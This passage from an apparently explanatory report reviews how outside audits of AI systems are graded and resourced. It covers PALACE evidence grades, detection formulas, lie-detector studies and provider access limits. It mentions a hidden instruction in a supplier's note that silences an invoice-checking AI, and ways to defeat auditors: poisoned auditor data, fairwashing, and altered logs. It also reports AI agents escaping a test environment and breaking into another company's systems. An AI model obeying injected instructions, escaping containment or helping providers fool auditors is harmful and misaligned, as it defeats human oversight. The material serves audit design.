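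The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a dishonest company needs only one weak point. Suppose a regulator used PALACE to audit OpenAI. The audit would score 3 for its principal, the regulator. It might score 2 for its substrate, because the auditor model is built on Qwen or LLaMA rather than an OpenAI model. But it would score at most 1 for its evidence, because OpenAI would control the training records and the reported counts. The overall grade would therefore be at most 1.

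A calculation in the paper shows why good scores elsewhere cannot make up for weak evidence. For a fault that the audited system has missed, the chance that the audit finds and reports it is

d × c if the evidence grade is high enough for that fault, and 0 otherwise

Here c is the chance that the auditor catches the fault and d is the chance that it then reports it. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an AI system that checks invoices. They set d at 1 for an auditor appointed by a regulator and using separate technology. Two of their four example faults leave a trace in ordinary logs. One is a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that stops the system from raising a warning, for which c is 0.859. The other is a duplicate invoice, for which c is 1 because a fixed rule can always catch it. With only the provider's logs, this auditor finds 85.9 percent of the first kind and all of the second,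 but none of the other two kinds, which can't be detected without protection against tampering.

The paper calculates these percentages from chosen rather than measured values, and warns against using the results as detection rates for real systems. The zero does not depend on those values, because it follows from the rule that the auditor needs sound evidence to find a fault.

Supplying false training labels is most like what they call fabrication before commitment, in which a provider invents a record before signing it. Only grade 3 evidence guards against this. Their four example faults do not include it, but they note that adding it would reduce worst-case detection to zero for every audit that relies on evidence below grade 3.

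The protocol comes closer than the assurance levels to covering an auditor model's training data, because it counts fine-tuning data as part of the substrate. Below the top grade, however, the score depends on whether the auditor and the audited system share components, not on who supplied or labelled the auditor's training data. The evidence grade covers every record used to support the audit's conclusion, but it is unclear from the protocol whether this includes training records. If training records are excluded, an audit that used well-verified customer requests and a poisoned auditor model could still receive a high grade.

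Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each important record to be labelled with the population it came from and what it leaves out, since a record can be authentic and still incomplete. This would have addressed the type of error in Facebook's data, but only if Facebook had known about the omission.

Their work also gives a way to estimate what an auditor gains from using several models. If n models make errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

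n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of models is worth more than two. The correlation would probably be high among models trained on the same poisoned records.

### Access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much each of the three resources improves an audit. Their auditor is a small neural network trained on labelled examples, so their set-up is closer to PALACE than the other two proposals are. They varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

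When the auditor estimated a classifier's fairness gap, more queries and a larger network helped most, since the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs. Access to the classifier's raw score and hidden layers mattered more when the auditor had to detect manipulation, in which the developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however much data it had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, seeing the raw score improved the result by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05.

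A third task was to detect lies by language models. With 3,000 training examples but no access to the model's internals, the auditor scored 0.90 on average. With 100 examples and access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92. A company that refuses access therefore cannot always make up for the lack of access by supplying more data.

The lie detectors worked much less well on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and adding more examples of the original kind often lowered it further. A provider could therefore also weaken an auditor model without false labels, by supplying accurate records that differ from the cases the auditor will face.

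Goyal and colleagues calculated the labels themselves or took them from a public benchmark, so they did not test labels supplied by an audited company. They describe their method as one for researchers who know the true values. They show how useful a given amount of honestly labelled data is, but do not address how an auditor should obtain it. None of the three proposals sets a rule for who may supply or label the data that trains an auditor's own model.

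### Why providers limit access

Providers have legitimate reasons to withhold the evidence that would settle these questions. Cen and Alur name trade secrets, privacy and security as the main ones. Customers' requests can contain personal data, which even EU regulators may handle only as far as necessary and proportionate. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the provider's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some material, and that an auditor who works for several AI companies might pass information between competitors.

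The Digital Services Act lets a platform ask the authorities to change a researcher's data request if fulfilling it would seriously endanger the service's security or expose trade secrets.

Cen and Alur recommend that auditors at least be able to send a system queries of their choice and see the answers. This access reveals neither the algorithm nor the training data, and the same test works on many systems. They also argue that such evidence can be attributed to the system with certainty. That holds only if the provider connects auditors to the same system its customers use, which a fairwashing provider does not do. Query access is also of limited use for auditing hidden tokens, because the provider supplies the token count returned with each answer.

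Deeper access often comes with restrictions. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

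Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors more access without exposing secrets. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, or run their tests in a secure environment where the company cannot watch or influence them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested such an environment, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

In a token audit, the auditor could count the tokens in a random sample of the provider's logs on site and take away only the totals. This would answer the objection about trade secrets, but the provider could still have padded the reasoning traces or altered the logs beforehand.
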